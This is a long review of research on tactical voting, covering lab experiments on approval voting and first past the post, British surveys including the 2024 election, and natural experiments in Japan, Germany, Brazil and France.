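Bouton and colleagues found that students made fewer mistakes under approval voting than under first past the post. The error rates were 4 and 9 percent of ballots respectively when there were seven grey votes, and 5 and 11 percent when there were nine. These rates are not directly comparable, because more ballots count as correct under approval voting. In the approval equilibrium that Bouton and colleagues used as their standard, a student with a blue ball does equally well by approving blue alone or both colours, so either ballot is correct. Under first past the post with nine grey votes, only a vote for the colour the group had settled on is correct. If a best response instead means the single best ballot given what a voter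 expects others to do, approval voting is harder, because the voter must choose between two sensible ballots whose value depends on which tie is more likely.

The meaning of "efficient" also differs. In the Bonn experiment, only majority voters earned money, and they all earned the same amount. The computer-controlled grey voters lost nothing when grey lost, so any rule that blocked grey would look efficient. Bouton and colleagues prove that when majority voters share interests in this way, approval voting always has an equilibrium that pays them more than any equilibrium under first past the post.

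When voters want different things, defeating the Condorcet loser does not always give the group the highest total payoff. In the groups of fourteen, a win for Orange or Green pays the whole group $14.80, and a win for Blue, the Condorcet loser, pays $13.80. If Blue's six supporters had each earned $2.10 from a win instead of $1.90, electing Blue would have been the efficient result. In Granic's groups, a win for B, the Condorcet loser, pays 460 units in total, and a win for A pays 440.

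Bassi's finding is therefore compatible with the Bonn results. It gives reason to doubt that approval voting raises total earnings in every electorate or spares voters from thinking tactically. It provides little evidence about how often approval voting lets a divided majority's worst candidate win, which the other experiments measured directly.

### Small groups, assigned values and repeated elections

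A single vote is far more likely to decide a laboratory election than a real one. Three-quarters of the approval elections in the groups of fourteen ended in a tie or a one-vote win, so a careful voter could expect to earn noticeably more than a careless one. These experiments cannot show how many people would stop working out their best vote in a large constituency, where doing so gains them almost nothing. Small groups also make some tactics look more practical than they are. Two or three of Blue's supporters could bring a fading rival back into contention by themselves, but in a real election thousands of people would have to act together.

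*Voting for Compromises* describes three experiments with 5,820 participants in small, medium-sized and large electorates. First past the post often selected selfish options, while approval voting and the Borda count favoured fairer or more efficient ones. Approval voting's advantage in choosing compromises is therefore unlikely to arise only in tiny groups, though these experiments were about compromise in general rather than a majority trying to block one candidate.

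The experimenters also choose how much voters like their second choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was worth 0.69 in the groups of fourteen and 0.5 in the Bonn experiment. In the game between two blocs, approval voting did much worse as that value fell. None of these experiments tested a majority whose two halves strongly dislike each other's candidates, the case that should most worry supporters of approval voting. The candidates were also colours on a screen, which did not arouse the distaste that might stop someone from approving a politician they oppose.

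Nobody campaigned for Orange or Green, so these elections could not test Nagel's argument about rival candidates. Voters in most of the elections knew exactly how many people were in each camp. When Granic withheld this information, the Condorcet loser's share of wins rose by 12 percentage points under first past the post and by 7 under approval voting.

Repetition matters most for the comparison between the two rules. Under first past the post, the Bonn groups needed between 21 and 83 elections to unite reliably behind one colour. With an election every four years and the same candidates each time, the quickest group would have taken more than eighty years. Polls can speed this up. When there were polls, all six of Blue's outright wins under first past the post came in the early rounds, five of them in the first two. But a real contest with new candidates is more like the first election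 in a series than the last. In the first elections held by each group of fourteen without polls, Blue won four of six under first past the post and none of six under approval voting. Those twelve elections are too few to measure the difference, and only the first two groups under each rule were new to the game, because the experimenters formed the other groups from the same 28 people.

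## Surveys of voters

Unlike experimenters, survey researchers have to ask voters whom they prefer. They identify tactical votes in two main ways. One is to ask people why they voted as they did and count those who say they were trying to keep another party out. The other is to ask people to rate the parties, compare the ratings with their votes, and work out whether each voter's favourite had a realistic chance locally.

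Asking voters about their motives relies on them knowing and remembering their reasons. Comparing their votes with their ratings of the parties avoids that problem but can misclassify other behaviour, such as voting for a popular local MP, as tactical.

### All voters, or only those with a reason to switch

Most voters have no reason to vote tactically, because their favourite is one of the leading local candidates. The share of voters who vote tactically therefore depends on both how many have a reason to and how many of those do so.

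Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, separated the two. They used the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey, for the general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015. For each of 24,923 voters, they calculated how much the voter could expect to gain by abandoning their favourite for the best alternative. The calculation uses the same factors as the decision rule for first past the post, but allows for any number of parties. They used the voter's ratings of the parties from 0 to 10 as the values of each result. They estimated the chances of a tie with a model centred on the constituency's actual result, with a spread that matches the errors of good forecasts. In this model, a party expected to win 30 percent would finish within five points of that about two times in three.

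Two voters who rank the parties in the same order can have reason to vote differently. In Colne Valley in 2010, the Conservatives won and Labour finished narrowly behind the Liberal Democrats. A Labour supporter who rated the Liberal Democrats almost as highly as Labour would have done better to vote Liberal Democrat, while one who rated them almost as low as the Conservatives would have done better to stay with Labour.

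| | Voters | Voted for the best alternative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stood to gain by switching | 8,066 | 3,124 | 38.7% |
| Did not stand to gain | 16,857 | 586 | 3.5% |
| All | 24,923 | 3,710 | 14.9% |

In these data, 15 percent of all voters voted tactically, as did 39 percent of those who stood to gain from it. The 3.5 percent in the second row, for voters who did not stand to gain, includes misjudgements of the race, protest votes and errors in the ratings, so Eggers and Vivyan subtract it from the 39 percent and report a gap of about 35 points. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) cites this as showing that roughly 35 percent of British voters were strategic. But the gap is the difference between two rates, and only 12.5 percent of all voters cast a tactical vote from which they stood to gain.

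People switched more often the more they stood to gain, so tactical voters are not a fixed group. About half switched in the tenth of the sample with most to gain. Even their expected gains were tiny. In Oxford West and Abingdon in 2010, where the Conservatives narrowly beat the Liberal Democrats, Eggers and Vivyan estimated the chance of a tie at about 8 in 100,000. A Green supporter who rated the Liberal Democrats 10 and the Conservatives 0 would have gained an average of 0.0008 of a point by switching to the Liberal Democrats. Many voters still responded to incentives of this size, which fits Myerson's reply to the objection that one vote never decides an election.

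### The British general election of 2024

Labour won the British general election of 4 July 2024, ending fourteen years of Conservative government. It took 411 of the 650 seats with just under 34 percent of the vote, 1.6 points more than in 2019, when it won 202 seats. The Conservatives fell to 121 seats. The centrist Liberal Democrats went from 11 seats to 72, while their share of the vote rose from 11.5 to 12.2 percent. Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party to the right of the Conservatives, won five seats with 14.3 percent. In 554 constituencies the winner had less than half of the vote, according to *A System Out of Step* (2024) by the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for proportional representation.

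Miori and Green (2025), in *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*, examined how far tactical voting could explain these results. They used the British Election Study's internet panel, which questions the same people repeatedly. They took a respondent's favourite to be the party with the highest rating, provided it scored at least 5 out of 10. Respondents also scored each party's chance of winning their constituency from 0 to 100, and Miori and Green treated the two parties with the highest scores as the race the respondent expected. They then estimated how likely people in England were to vote after all for the party they had preferred during the campaign. Their coefficients imply roughly these probabilities:

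| Favourite party | Expected a Conservative–Labour race | Expected a Conservative–Liberal Democrat race |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 93% | 54% |
| Liberal Democrats | 46% | 86% |
| Greens | 31% | 23% |
| Conservatives | 87% | 86% |

Labour and Liberal Democrat supporters were about 40 percentage points less likely to vote for their own party when they thought it had no realistic chance of winning. Most Green supporters voted for another party in both kinds of race, since the Greens were not contenders in either.

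A second analysis accounted for how close people thought the race was. Liberal Democrat supporters who expected a race between the Conservatives and Labour voted Labour most often when they thought it was close, and less often when either party looked safe. Labour supporters voted Liberal Democrat much more often when they expected a close race between the Liberal Democrats and the Conservatives. These results fit the usual expectation that tactical voting is more common in close races. Myatt disputed that expectation, but his argument concerned actual margins, and Miori and Green measured perceived ones. Green supporters were more likely to vote Green when they thought Labour was far ahead and did not need their help.

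Among people who expected a race between Labour and the Liberal Democrats, Liberal Democrat supporters voted Labour more often the safer they thought Labour was. Blocking does not explain this result, because these voters had nobody to block. Perhaps people who were already drawn to Labour also overestimated its chances.

Other evidence from the same panel suggests that the movement was concentrated where it could hurt the Conservatives. *The Liberal Democrats in 2024* (Griffiths, Green and Fieldhouse, 2024) found that 44 percent of people who had voted Labour in 2019 switched to the Liberal Democrats where that party was the Conservatives' main challenger, compared with only about 9 percent across the whole panel in Miori and Green's figures. Switching between elections does not prove tactical voting, because people also change their minds about parties. But a general shift in opinion would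 not explain why so many more Labour voters switched in the seats where the Liberal Democrats could win.

Griffiths and colleagues also explain why blocking the Conservatives appealed to so many people. Before Labour's 1997 victory, Liberal Democrat supporters had warmed to Labour. By 2024, they had instead grown more hostile to the Conservatives, a change that began around 2015, when the two parties' coalition government ended. Labour supporters had come to like the Liberal Democrats more. Both changes gave these voters more to gain from replacing a Conservative with the other party's candidate.

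### The other divided vote

The parties of the right had a similar reason to cooperate, but their voters hardly cooperated. Among Reform UK supporters, 72 percent ranked the Conservatives second, and 52 percent of Conservative supporters ranked Reform second. The links between Labour and the Liberal Democrats were weaker, with 31 percent of Labour supporters ranking the Liberal Democrats second and 35 percent of Liberal Democrat supporters ranking Labour second.

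Miori and Green's model implies that Conservative supporters who expected a race between Labour and Reform still voted Conservative about 81 percent of the time. Reform supporters were somewhat less likely to vote Reform where they expected it to trail, but no more likely to vote Conservative when they thought the race was close. In many of the seats Labour took from the Conservatives, the Conservatives and Reform together had more votes than Labour.

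A ranking does not show how much more a voter likes their second choice than their third. Under the decision rule, a Reform supporter who rates the Conservatives 2 and Labour 1 has little to gain by switching. Many Reform voters in 2024 may have felt this way, because 77 percent of them had voted Conservative in 2019 and had just decided to leave the party. Commentators had also predicted a large Labour majority for weeks, so many voters may have seen no point in trying to prevent one. Miori and Green did not test these motives, but they conclude that the Conservatives' late warnings of a Labour "supermajority" probably had little effect in individual constituencies.

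### Mistakes about the local race

Miori and Green also compared the race that people in England expected with the two parties that finished first and second in their constituency.

| Leading two parties | Thought they lived in such a seat | Did live in one | Share of those who thought so who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives and Labour | 38.6% | 58.5% | 71.9% |
| Labour and Liberal Democrats | 16.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
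| Labour and Reform UK | 14.0% | 14.6% | 30.0% |
| Conservatives and Liberal Democrats | 11.4% | 15.7% | 63.5% |
| Labour and Greens | 7.3% | 7.6% | 28.2% |
| Conservatives and Reform UK | 5.8% | 1.9% | 9.8% |

The most common mistake was to expect a race between Labour and the Liberal Democrats, which 16.5 percent of respondents did, although only 1.3 percent lived in such a seat. About as many respondents expected a race between Labour and Reform as lived in one, but seven in ten of those who expected it were wrong. Overall, only about 43 percent of respondents identified both leading parties in their seat.

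Some of these mistakes were harmless. A Labour supporter in a Conservative–Labour marginal who thought the Liberal Democrats were the main rival would still have voted Labour. But a Liberal Democrat supporter with the same belief would have had no reason to switch to Labour, leaving it with one vote fewer against the Conservatives. The comparison is also strict because it uses the final result, so a voter who expected the Conservatives to come second is counted as wrong even if Reform overtook them by a few votes.

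Miori and Green's main finding is that people acted sensibly on what they believed about the race. Because some of those beliefs were wrong, their votes did not necessarily help to defeat the party they disliked. Eggers and Vivyan instead asked whether people voted in their own interests given the actual state of the race, however they reached their decision. In their data, people who correctly predicted the local winner responded more strongly to tactical incentives.

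Before the election, Best for Britain (2024), a pro-European group that wanted the Conservatives out of office, cited Political Studies Association research which found that two in three people could not name the party likely to come second locally. To help inform voters, the group recommended a candidate in each of 451 constituencies on its website.

### Why the headline figures differ

Best for Britain and the Electoral Reform Society both commissioned polls on how many people voted tactically in 2024, and the results differed widely.

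| Poll | Timing | Share voting tactically |
|---|---|---|
| Savanta for the Electoral Reform Society | 7–9 June | 23% |
| Savanta for the Electoral Reform Society | 28–30 June | 26% |
| YouGov for the Electoral Reform Society | 8–12 July, after the vote | 28% |
| Best for Britain | Three weeks after the vote | 17% |

The YouGov poll had 8,426 respondents and Best for Britain's had 2,021, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the 11-point gap between them. Differences in their questions are a more likely cause. Savanta asked people to choose between voting for the party they most preferred, however likely it was to win, and voting for the "best-positioned" party to keep out another party they disliked. A Labour supporter in a Conservative–Labour marginal could reasonably choose the second answer while voting for their favourite party. A week before the election, 33 percent of people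 who intended to vote Labour chose that answer, and some of them were thinking strategically but still voting for their favourite party.

Best for Britain (2024) asked whether people had voted for a party because it was their "preference in my seat" or had voted tactically to stop another party. That wording could undercount tactical voters, because someone who liked the Greens best but had settled on Labour as the only local party worth backing might honestly call Labour their preference in that seat. The timing also differed from that of YouGov's survey, whose interviews began four days after the election.

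The Electoral Reform Society's list of key numbers gives the share of voters who voted tactically as "1 in 3", but its own poll after the election found 28 percent. Polls on intentions also produce large numbers. In June, Best for Britain found that 40 percent of 22,149 adults would consider voting tactically to change the government, and another 14 percent to keep it. Many of those people presumably found that their favourite was already in contention, or decided not to switch.

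### Did tactical votes decide ninety-one seats?

Best for Britain estimated from its poll that the Conservatives lost 91 seats because of tactical voting, 62 of them to Labour and 29 to the Liberal Democrats. Of those who voted Labour, 80.7 percent said it was the party they preferred, so in each Labour target seat the group kept 80.7 percent of Labour's vote and split the rest equally between the Liberal Democrats and the Greens. In Liberal Democrat target seats, it kept 68.7 percent of the party's vote and split the rest between Labour and the Greens. It then checked whether the Conservatives would have won each seat.

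In Cities of London and Westminster, this cuts Labour from 39.0 percent to 31.5, just below the Conservatives' 32.1. But the method assumes that nobody in these seats voted tactically for the Conservatives, although 7.9 percent of Conservative voters in the same poll said they had. Deducting that share as well would leave the Conservatives on 29.6 percent, and Labour would keep the seat.

The Liberal Democrat figure is also uncertain. If the sample matched the national vote, it included no more than about 250 Liberal Democrat voters, so sampling error could move the party's tactical share by about six points either way. The group may have underestimated tactical support in the party's target seats, because it applied a national average to them and the figures from Griffiths and colleagues suggest that tactical support was higher there.

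Lockwood and Kirkland (2024), in *Tactical voting*, doubt that tactical votes affected more than a few seats. They cite polling in which 19 percent of voters intended to vote mainly to keep a party out, about the same as in 2017. They also note that Labour's and the Liberal Democrats' national shares both rose slightly, and infer that voters moving from right to left mattered more than voters switching between the two parties.

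National vote shares are poor evidence on tactical voting, because switches between parties in different constituencies cancel out. In Miori and Green's panel, 755 people moved from the Liberal Democrats to Labour and 579 moved the other way. Those movements nearly balance nationally but could have helped each party in the seats where it needed votes. Lockwood and Kirkland are more convincing when they observe that the Conservative vote fell so far that many seats would have changed hands without tactical voting.

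The rate of tactical voting does not by itself determine its effect on election results. *The dynamics of strategic voting* (2024) cites research that found similar rates in the British elections of 1997 and 2001 but a greater effect on the results in 1997. The effect depends on where tactical voters live and how close the contests are, so measuring it requires election returns.

### Who votes tactically

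If some groups are better at tactical voting than others, they will get the results they want more often. To compare groups, Eggers and Vivyan calculated the gap between the two rates in their table (38.7 and 3.5 percent overall) separately for each group.

Age made the largest difference. The gap was 28 points for voters under 30, 36 for those aged 30 to 59 and 38 for those over 60. It was 40 points for the richest third of the sample and 33 for the poorest, though the income difference varied between elections. Education made little difference. Women were slightly more responsive than men, and people who preferred Labour to the Conservatives were slightly more responsive than those with the opposite preference. The differences by age and income remained when Eggers and Vivyan compared people who stood to gain similar amounts.

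Young people seem to vote less tactically partly by choice. In 2015, the survey asked whether a vote for a small party is wasted, and whether people should vote for the party they like most even if it is unlikely to win. When Eggers and Vivyan accounted for these answers, much of the age difference disappeared, but the income difference did not. Political knowledge and beliefs about the local race explained little of either difference. Some younger voters may care more about building up a party for future elections, in which case their votes are not wasted from their point of view.

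These differences are small compared with those in turnout. Only about a third of voters could have gained from a tactical vote, so the age difference amounts to about 3 more wasted votes per 100 among the young than among the old. In 2015, the two groups' abstention rates differed by about 34 percentage points.

A Canadian follow-up by Eggers, Daniel Rubenson and Peter Loewen found that better educated and richer voters tend to vote more strategically, according to the Munk School's *A new study by Peter Loewen in the Journal of Politics* (2021). The British study found the same pattern for income but not for education, so neither study establishes a general rule about educated voters.

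Down and Han (2024), in *Affective polarization and strategic voting in Britain*, used British Election Study data from 2015, 2017 and 2019. They found that third-party supporters were more inclined to vote tactically the more their feelings about their constituency's two main parties differed, as the decision rule predicts.

### Other countries

*Why Bother?* (2022), which used Canadian data, found that tactical voting was heavily concentrated among people who preferred a party outside the national top two. Supporters of the two largest parties had the same incentive where their party was out of the running locally, but they voted tactically much less often. *Why Bother?* also found that some people whose favourite party was locally weak, especially supporters of the New Democrats, the Greens and the People's Party, were less likely to vote. Rates of tactical voting among voters exclude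 people who abstain, so they can understate how many people react to their party having no chance locally.

Estimates elsewhere range widely. *The dynamics of strategic voting* cites a survey by Heath and Ziegfeld that found little tactical voting in the 2017 election in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. It also describes the 2010 Senate race in Florida, where voters readily switched from the Democrat, Kendrick Meek, to the independent Charlie Crist when evidence suggested Crist was more likely to beat the eventual winner, the Republican Marco Rubio. *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (2018) cites a study of American primaries in which only about 13 percent of voters were clearly strategic, slightly more than the share who seemed to vote at random. Kawai and Watanabe's estimate from Japanese elections is much higher, at 63 to 85 percent.

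These figures do not show which countries' voters are more tactical. The Japanese estimate is the share of voters who would vote strategically if they had reason to. Where a figure is a share of all voters, a low one may only mean that most people's favourites had a chance of winning.

### Reasons given afterwards

People's explanations of their votes are often hard to classify. Eggers and Vivyan compared their measure with a stricter one, based on *Definition and measurement of tactical voting*, which counts a vote as tactical only if the voter says it was and their ratings do not contradict this. The stricter measure gave a substantially lower rate of tactical voting, but that rate also rose with the gain from switching.

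Between 5 and 12 percent of people who had voted for the best alternative, depending on the year, gave no reason. Others gave an ambiguous one, such as "I dread a Tory government", which could explain a vote for either a favourite or a substitute. Still others said they had chosen the best party, although they had rated a different one higher. They may have forgotten their reasons, changed their minds, or adjusted their explanations afterwards.

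Ratings can also change after the vote. Someone who votes Liberal Democrat to block a Conservative may feel warmer towards the Liberal Democrats a week later, so a researcher who asks only then may wrongly record the vote as sincere. Miori and Green reduced this risk by using preferences from the campaign and votes reported after the election. Eggers and Vivyan relied mainly on ratings that people gave just after voting, but their results by age and income held up when preferences were measured in other ways.

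Many voters have no single favourite. In Miori and Green's English sample, 23 percent gave two or more parties the same top rating, and the researchers left them out. Among those with a two-way tie, 17.5 percent tied Labour with the Liberal Democrats and 22 percent tied the Conservatives with Reform. These people can back whichever of the two is stronger locally without abandoning a favourite, so their votes help to block a candidate but are not counted as tactical under the usual definition.

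A more serious problem is that a party's local strength may affect how much people like it. Blais and Gschwend (2010) describe a comparison of elections in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel that suggested tactical voting might be equally common under first past the post, two-round systems and proportional representation. That would be surprising, because a vote for a small party is much less likely to be wasted under proportional representation.

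Eggers, Li and Rubenson (2026), in *Strategic voting or confounding?*, argue that this pattern comes from the surveys rather than the voters. They reproduced it with a more comprehensive dataset, then applied the same method to party identification (the party people feel they belong to). The method still found apparently strategic behaviour, although nobody has a tactical reason to change the party they identify with. A more rigorous design reduced the problem but did not remove it.

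The same doubt applies to the British studies, because people in a Liberal Democrat stronghold may vote for the party after years of local campaigning, whatever they think of its chances. Local campaigning less easily explains why Liberal Democrat supporters voted Labour most often when they thought the race between Labour and the Conservatives was close, and less often when they thought Labour was safely ahead. If Labour's local popularity had been the only influence, they should have voted for it most where it was strongest.

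## Election returns and natural experiments

Official results don't depend on what people remember or admit, but they record only votes, not voters' preferences. Suppose a town reports 46 votes for A, 45 for C and 9 for B. Sixteen of B's supporters may have switched to A, or B may never have had more than nine supporters. Spenkuch (2013), in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, cites a proof by Arianna Degan and Antonio Merlo that sincere voters with suitable preferences could have produced any set of votes in a single election. Researchers who use returns must therefore make an assumption about what voters wanted or compare similar voters who faced different incentives.

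### Cox's ratio

Cox's index of desertion, the third-placed candidate's votes divided by the runner-up's, can be calculated from election returns alone. If the theory is right, the ratios across many districts should cluster near 0 and near 1.

The evidence for this is mixed. According to Spenkuch, Cox found that votes in Japan's multi-member districts roughly matched the theory, while a wider comparison of electoral systems found signs of strategic voting in some but not others. Myatt argues that English constituencies fit neither pattern.

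A draft of *Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kawai and Watanabe, 2010) reports average results from Japan's 2005 general election that give an idea of the ratios in single-seat districts.

| Districts | Winner | Runner-up | Third | Third divided by runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 with three candidates | 52.9% | 38.7% | 8.3% | 0.22 |
| 17 with four candidates | 41.2% | 31.8% | 21.1% | 0.66 |

The last column divides one average by another, so it hides the variation between districts. The low ratio of 0.22 may also reflect weak support rather than desertion, because the third candidate was usually a Communist and few voters favoured the Communists. When Kawai and Watanabe simulated the election with everyone voting for their favourite, the Communists' average share rose only from 7.7 percent to between 8.4 and 10.2 percent. The ratio of their vote to the opposition Democratic Party's was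 0.20 in the real election and between 0.19 and 0.25 in the simulation. If the simulation is right, a low ratio here gives almost no information about how much tactical voting there was.

### Japan: strategic voters who stay with their favourite

In the published study, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) use the same election to estimate how many voters think about likely ties at all. The study covers 175 districts that each elected one member by first past the post. In most, the candidates came from the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the Democratic Party and the Communist Party. In 22 of the districts, former LDP politicians who opposed privatising the post office also stood.

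Japanese officials publish results by municipality, and the average district in the study contains about nine. Kawai and Watanabe first use the differences between municipalities to estimate voters' preferences. Everybody in a district chooses among the same candidates, and the model assumes that they all have the same beliefs about which candidates might tie. So if municipalities with more older people give a party more votes than otherwise similar municipalities in the same district, the difference must come from what older people want. Kawai and Watanabe make the same comparison for income and education.

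The second step compares similar municipalities in different districts. Suppose one liberal town is in a conservative district, where the liberal candidate has little chance, and another is in a liberal district, where the liberal may win. Sincere voters would vote the same way in both towns, but strategic voters in the first would switch to a centrist candidate. The more the results of similar towns diverge, the more strategic voters there must be.

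Kawai and Watanabe estimated that 63.4 to 84.9 percent of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 percent voted for someone other than their favourite. They call such votes "misaligned", while most other writers call them tactical. The estimates are ranges because Kawai and Watanabe could not observe voters' beliefs. Earlier studies had put strategic voting at 3 to 17 percent, but they argue that those studies measured misaligned votes.

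Strategic voters often have no reason to switch, which helps explain the gap between the two estimates. An LDP or Democratic supporter in a race between those two parties has no reason to switch, even if they vote strategically. Most of the voters who did have a reason were Communist supporters, and there were few of them. Under the decision rule for first past the post, a strategic voter who thinks every pair of candidates is equally likely to tie also always votes for their favorite.

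This also makes the larger estimate hard to check, because a strategic voter who thinks their favorite can win votes as a sincere one does. The 2010 draft put the strategic share at 75 to 80 percent, but its simulation of sincere voting implies that only about 8 to 24 percent of Communist supporters deserted their party. If three-quarters of them were strategic and knew that the Communist would lose, three-quarters should have deserted. In the model, these figures are consistent only if many of the strategic supporters believed that the Communist had a chance.

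In their draft, Kawai and Watanabe require only that a candidate with more votes be at least as likely as one with fewer to tie with any given rival. Voters may therefore believe that a Communist on 8 percent is as likely to tie with the LDP as a Democrat on 38 percent. A Democratic supporter who believed this, and who valued the Democrats at 10, the LDP at 7 and the Communists at 0, might vote LDP to keep the Communist out.

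The draft's seat estimates seem to depend on Democratic supporters who voted for the LDP in 2005. In the simulation of sincere voting, the LDP loses between 20 and 45 of its 131 seats, and the Democrats, who won 35, gain between 17 and 40. The Democrats' average share also rises, from 38.4 percent to between 40.6 and 43.8, so many of their supporters must have voted LDP in the real election. If tactical votes had come mainly from Communists trying to block the LDP, sincere voting would have hurt the Democrats.

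A simpler explanation is that the model underestimates how many people wanted the LDP to win that year. When the draft simulates proportional representation, the LDP gets about 27 percent of the vote and the post office rebels get about 32, although the rebels actually stood in only 22 districts. The small share of misaligned votes is plausible because few people had a reason to cast one, but the seat estimates deserve much less weight.

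### Germany: two votes on one ballot

German elections give a more direct measure of preferences because each voter casts two votes at the same time. The list vote goes to a party and almost entirely determines how many seats each party gets nationally. The candidate vote elects a local member by first past the post. A voter whose party has no chance locally can therefore support it with the list vote and use the candidate vote tactically.

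Spenkuch compared parties' list votes with their candidates' votes in the German federal elections of 2005 and 2009, using results from almost 89,000 polling precincts with an average of 821 eligible voters. Suppose that a party's list vote is 10 points higher in one precinct than in another. If everyone votes sincerely, its candidate's vote should also be about 10 points higher. If everyone votes strategically and the candidate has no chance, the difference should be zero, because all the party's supporters in both precincts vote for someone else.

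For candidates with no chance of winning, the difference was between 6.1 and 6.6 points, so about 35 percent of their supporters abandoned them. For the eventual winners and runners-up, it was 9.9 points, which suggests that list votes are a good guide to how people vote when their candidate has a chance. The comparison also accounts for how popular or well known each candidate is, because it uses the same candidate's results in different precincts.

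Voters who deserted their preferred candidate usually chose the candidate a blocking voter would choose. In 2009, about 83 percent of supporters of the liberal Free Democrats who abandoned their candidate voted for the candidate of their party's coalition partner, the Christian Democrats. Among Green deserters, 72 percent chose a Social Democrat. Voters were about three times as likely to desert when a candidate from an allied party was still in the race as when they had to choose between two opponents. Spenkuch estimated that about one district in ten would have elected a different candidate if everyone had voted sincerely, although many of these changes would have cancelled out nationally.

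The weak point is the assumption that people give their list vote to the party they prefer. Some Christian Democrats may have given their list vote to the Free Democrats to strengthen a coalition partner, and then voted for their own party's candidate. The results can't distinguish them from Free Democrats who deserted their own party's hopeless candidate to vote for the Christian Democrat. Spenkuch chose elections in which voters had little need to help a small party past the 5 percent threshold for seats, and more than 90 percent of adults surveyed before the 2009 election expected both the Free Democrats and the Greens to pass it. That removes one reason for lending a list vote, but people can also lend one to enlarge a coalition they favour. The 35 percent figure therefore probably somewhat overstates how many people desert their real favourite.

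Spenkuch also found a case that avoids this problem. Under the rules of the time, a party could gain a seat by losing votes. Each party's seats were divided among the states according to its list votes, and in each state the party kept either its share of those seats or the number of districts it had won, whichever was larger. Suppose a party is due ten seats, five in each of two states, and has won six districts in the first state and none in the second. It gets eleven seats, six in the first state and five in the second. If more list votes in the first state change the split to six and four, it gets only ten.

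Normally, nobody can tell in advance where extra votes will cost a party a seat. But in 2005 a right-wing candidate died during the campaign, and one district voted after all the others had reported. Voters there knew the other results and could see that this might happen. In *Please don't vote for me*, Spenkuch compared that district with districts where voters had no such incentive, and estimated that at least 9 percent of its voters had voted strategically. A later version of the study put the minimum at 8 percent. The estimate comes from one district with unusual publicity, but no ordinary theory of party loyalty explains why people would avoid voting for a party they wanted to help.

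*Expressive vs. strategic voters* (Spenkuch, 2018) uses the German system to test the theory that voters care only about their chance of deciding the result against the theory that they vote expressively. Neither theory explained the main patterns, and voters did not divide neatly into sincere and strategic types. The earlier figure of 35 percent is therefore better understood as how often voters desert their preferred candidate than as the size of a fixed group of tactical voters. The British surveys support this reading, since voters switched more often the more they stood to gain.

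### Why the estimates range from 3 to 85 percent

The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. The Japanese range of 63 to 85 percent includes strategic voters who stay with their favourite. The German 35 percent and the British 39 percent measure desertion only among voters whose favourite was out of the race or who stood to gain by switching. The surveys that report between 3 and 17 percent give tactical votes as a share of the whole electorate.

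The last two kinds of estimate can agree. If a third of voters prefer a candidate who has no chance, and 35 percent of them desert that candidate, then about 12 percent of all voters vote tactically. In a Japanese district where only a tenth of voters preferred the Communist, 3.5 percent of all voters would vote tactically at the same desertion rate, which is within Kawai and Watanabe's range for misaligned votes.

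The larger Japanese figure cannot be converted in this way, because it is a model estimate that depends on voters' beliefs, which nobody measured. Even if everyone used the same definition, estimates would still differ because voters' information and incentives vary between elections, so no single percentage can describe how tactical an electorate is. Spenkuch, for example, found more desertion in 2005 than in 2009.

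### Brazil: towns on either side of a threshold

Another approach is to compare how third candidates do under different voting rules. Brazilian municipalities with more than 200,000 voters elect their mayors in two rounds, with a runoff between the top two candidates if nobody wins a majority. Smaller municipalities use first past the post. In *A Regression Discontinuity Test of Strategic Voting and Duverger's Law*, Fujiwara (2011) compared municipalities just above and just below that threshold. A town with 199,000 voters should resemble one with 201,000 in almost every way except the voting rule, so a sudden difference in how they vote is probably due to the rule.

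In the example of the hundred voters, 16 of B's supporters have to switch from B to A to stop C in a one-round town. In a two-round town, all of B's supporters can vote for B in the first round, because A and C then go to a runoff that A wins by 55 to 45. Third-placed candidates should therefore do worse in one-round towns, and Fujiwara found that they did. Voters there left them for the top two, and the effect was stronger in close elections.

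Fujiwara can use this design without knowing voters' preferences, but it assumes that nothing else relevant changes at the threshold. The main worry is candidates' behaviour, since a politician who expects to finish third may not stand in a one-round town, and those who do stand may campaign differently. Fujiwara reports that neither the number of candidates nor their parties and observable characteristics can explain the effect. In a working paper on France, Pons and Tricaud (2017) still consider such studies difficult to interpret, because a voting rule can change who competes as well as how people vote. They also contrast Fujiwara's result with research by Bordignon, Nannicini and Tabellini.

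Even if the threshold isolates the effect of the voting rule, the comparison doesn't show what share of voters are tactical, because voters in two-round cities can also desert a weak candidate in the first round to help another reach the runoff. Fujiwara therefore measured the difference between two systems that both encourage some tactical voting. The result applies to cities with about 200,000 voters and may not hold in villages or national elections. It is good evidence that first past the post leads some voters to desert weak candidates, but weaker evidence of how many do.

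### France: when a third candidate stays in the race

French parliamentary elections usually go to a second round a week after the first. The top two candidates qualify automatically, and a third qualifies if they have won the votes of more than 12.5 percent of registered citizens, so if 60 percent of registered citizens vote, a third candidate needs almost 21 percent of the votes. With three candidates, the second round works like an election under first past the post.

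*Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2018) compares races where the third candidate just passed the threshold with races where the third candidate just missed it. The number of candidates therefore varies for a reason that has little to do with local opinion, and the method does not depend on guesses about what voters believe. The sample has 7,257 races, 3,799 from parliamentary elections between 1978 and 2012 and the rest from local elections in 2011 and 2015. Because candidates who qualify can still withdraw, Pons and Tricaud adjusted their estimates to reflect the races in which the third candidate actually stood.

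The working paper by Pons and Tricaud gives the effects as shares of registered citizens:

| Effect of having a third candidate in the second round | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Turnout | +3.6 |
| Blank and spoiled ballots | −3.6 |
| Votes for any candidate | +7.2 |
| Votes for the top two candidates | −6.0 |

Together, the last two rows imply that third candidates won the votes of about 13.2 percent of registered citizens in the second round. They had won about 12.5 percent in the first round, since the comparison is between races close to the threshold. So as a group they lost almost no support, even though voters had seen the first-round result and knew who was third. Some of their supporters may have left and been replaced by supporters of eliminated candidates, but there is no sign of the mass desertion that Palfrey's theorem predicts.

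Pons and Tricaud divide the third candidate's voters into "switchers", who would have voted for one of the top two if the third candidate had been absent, and "loyal" voters, who would not have. Switchers make up between 45.5 and 72.7 percent of the third candidate's voters. The range is wide because the results do not show how the extra people who turned out voted. If they all voted for the third candidate, switchers account for only the 6 points that the top two lost. If they voted for one of the top two, more switchers must have left those candidates to produce the same loss.

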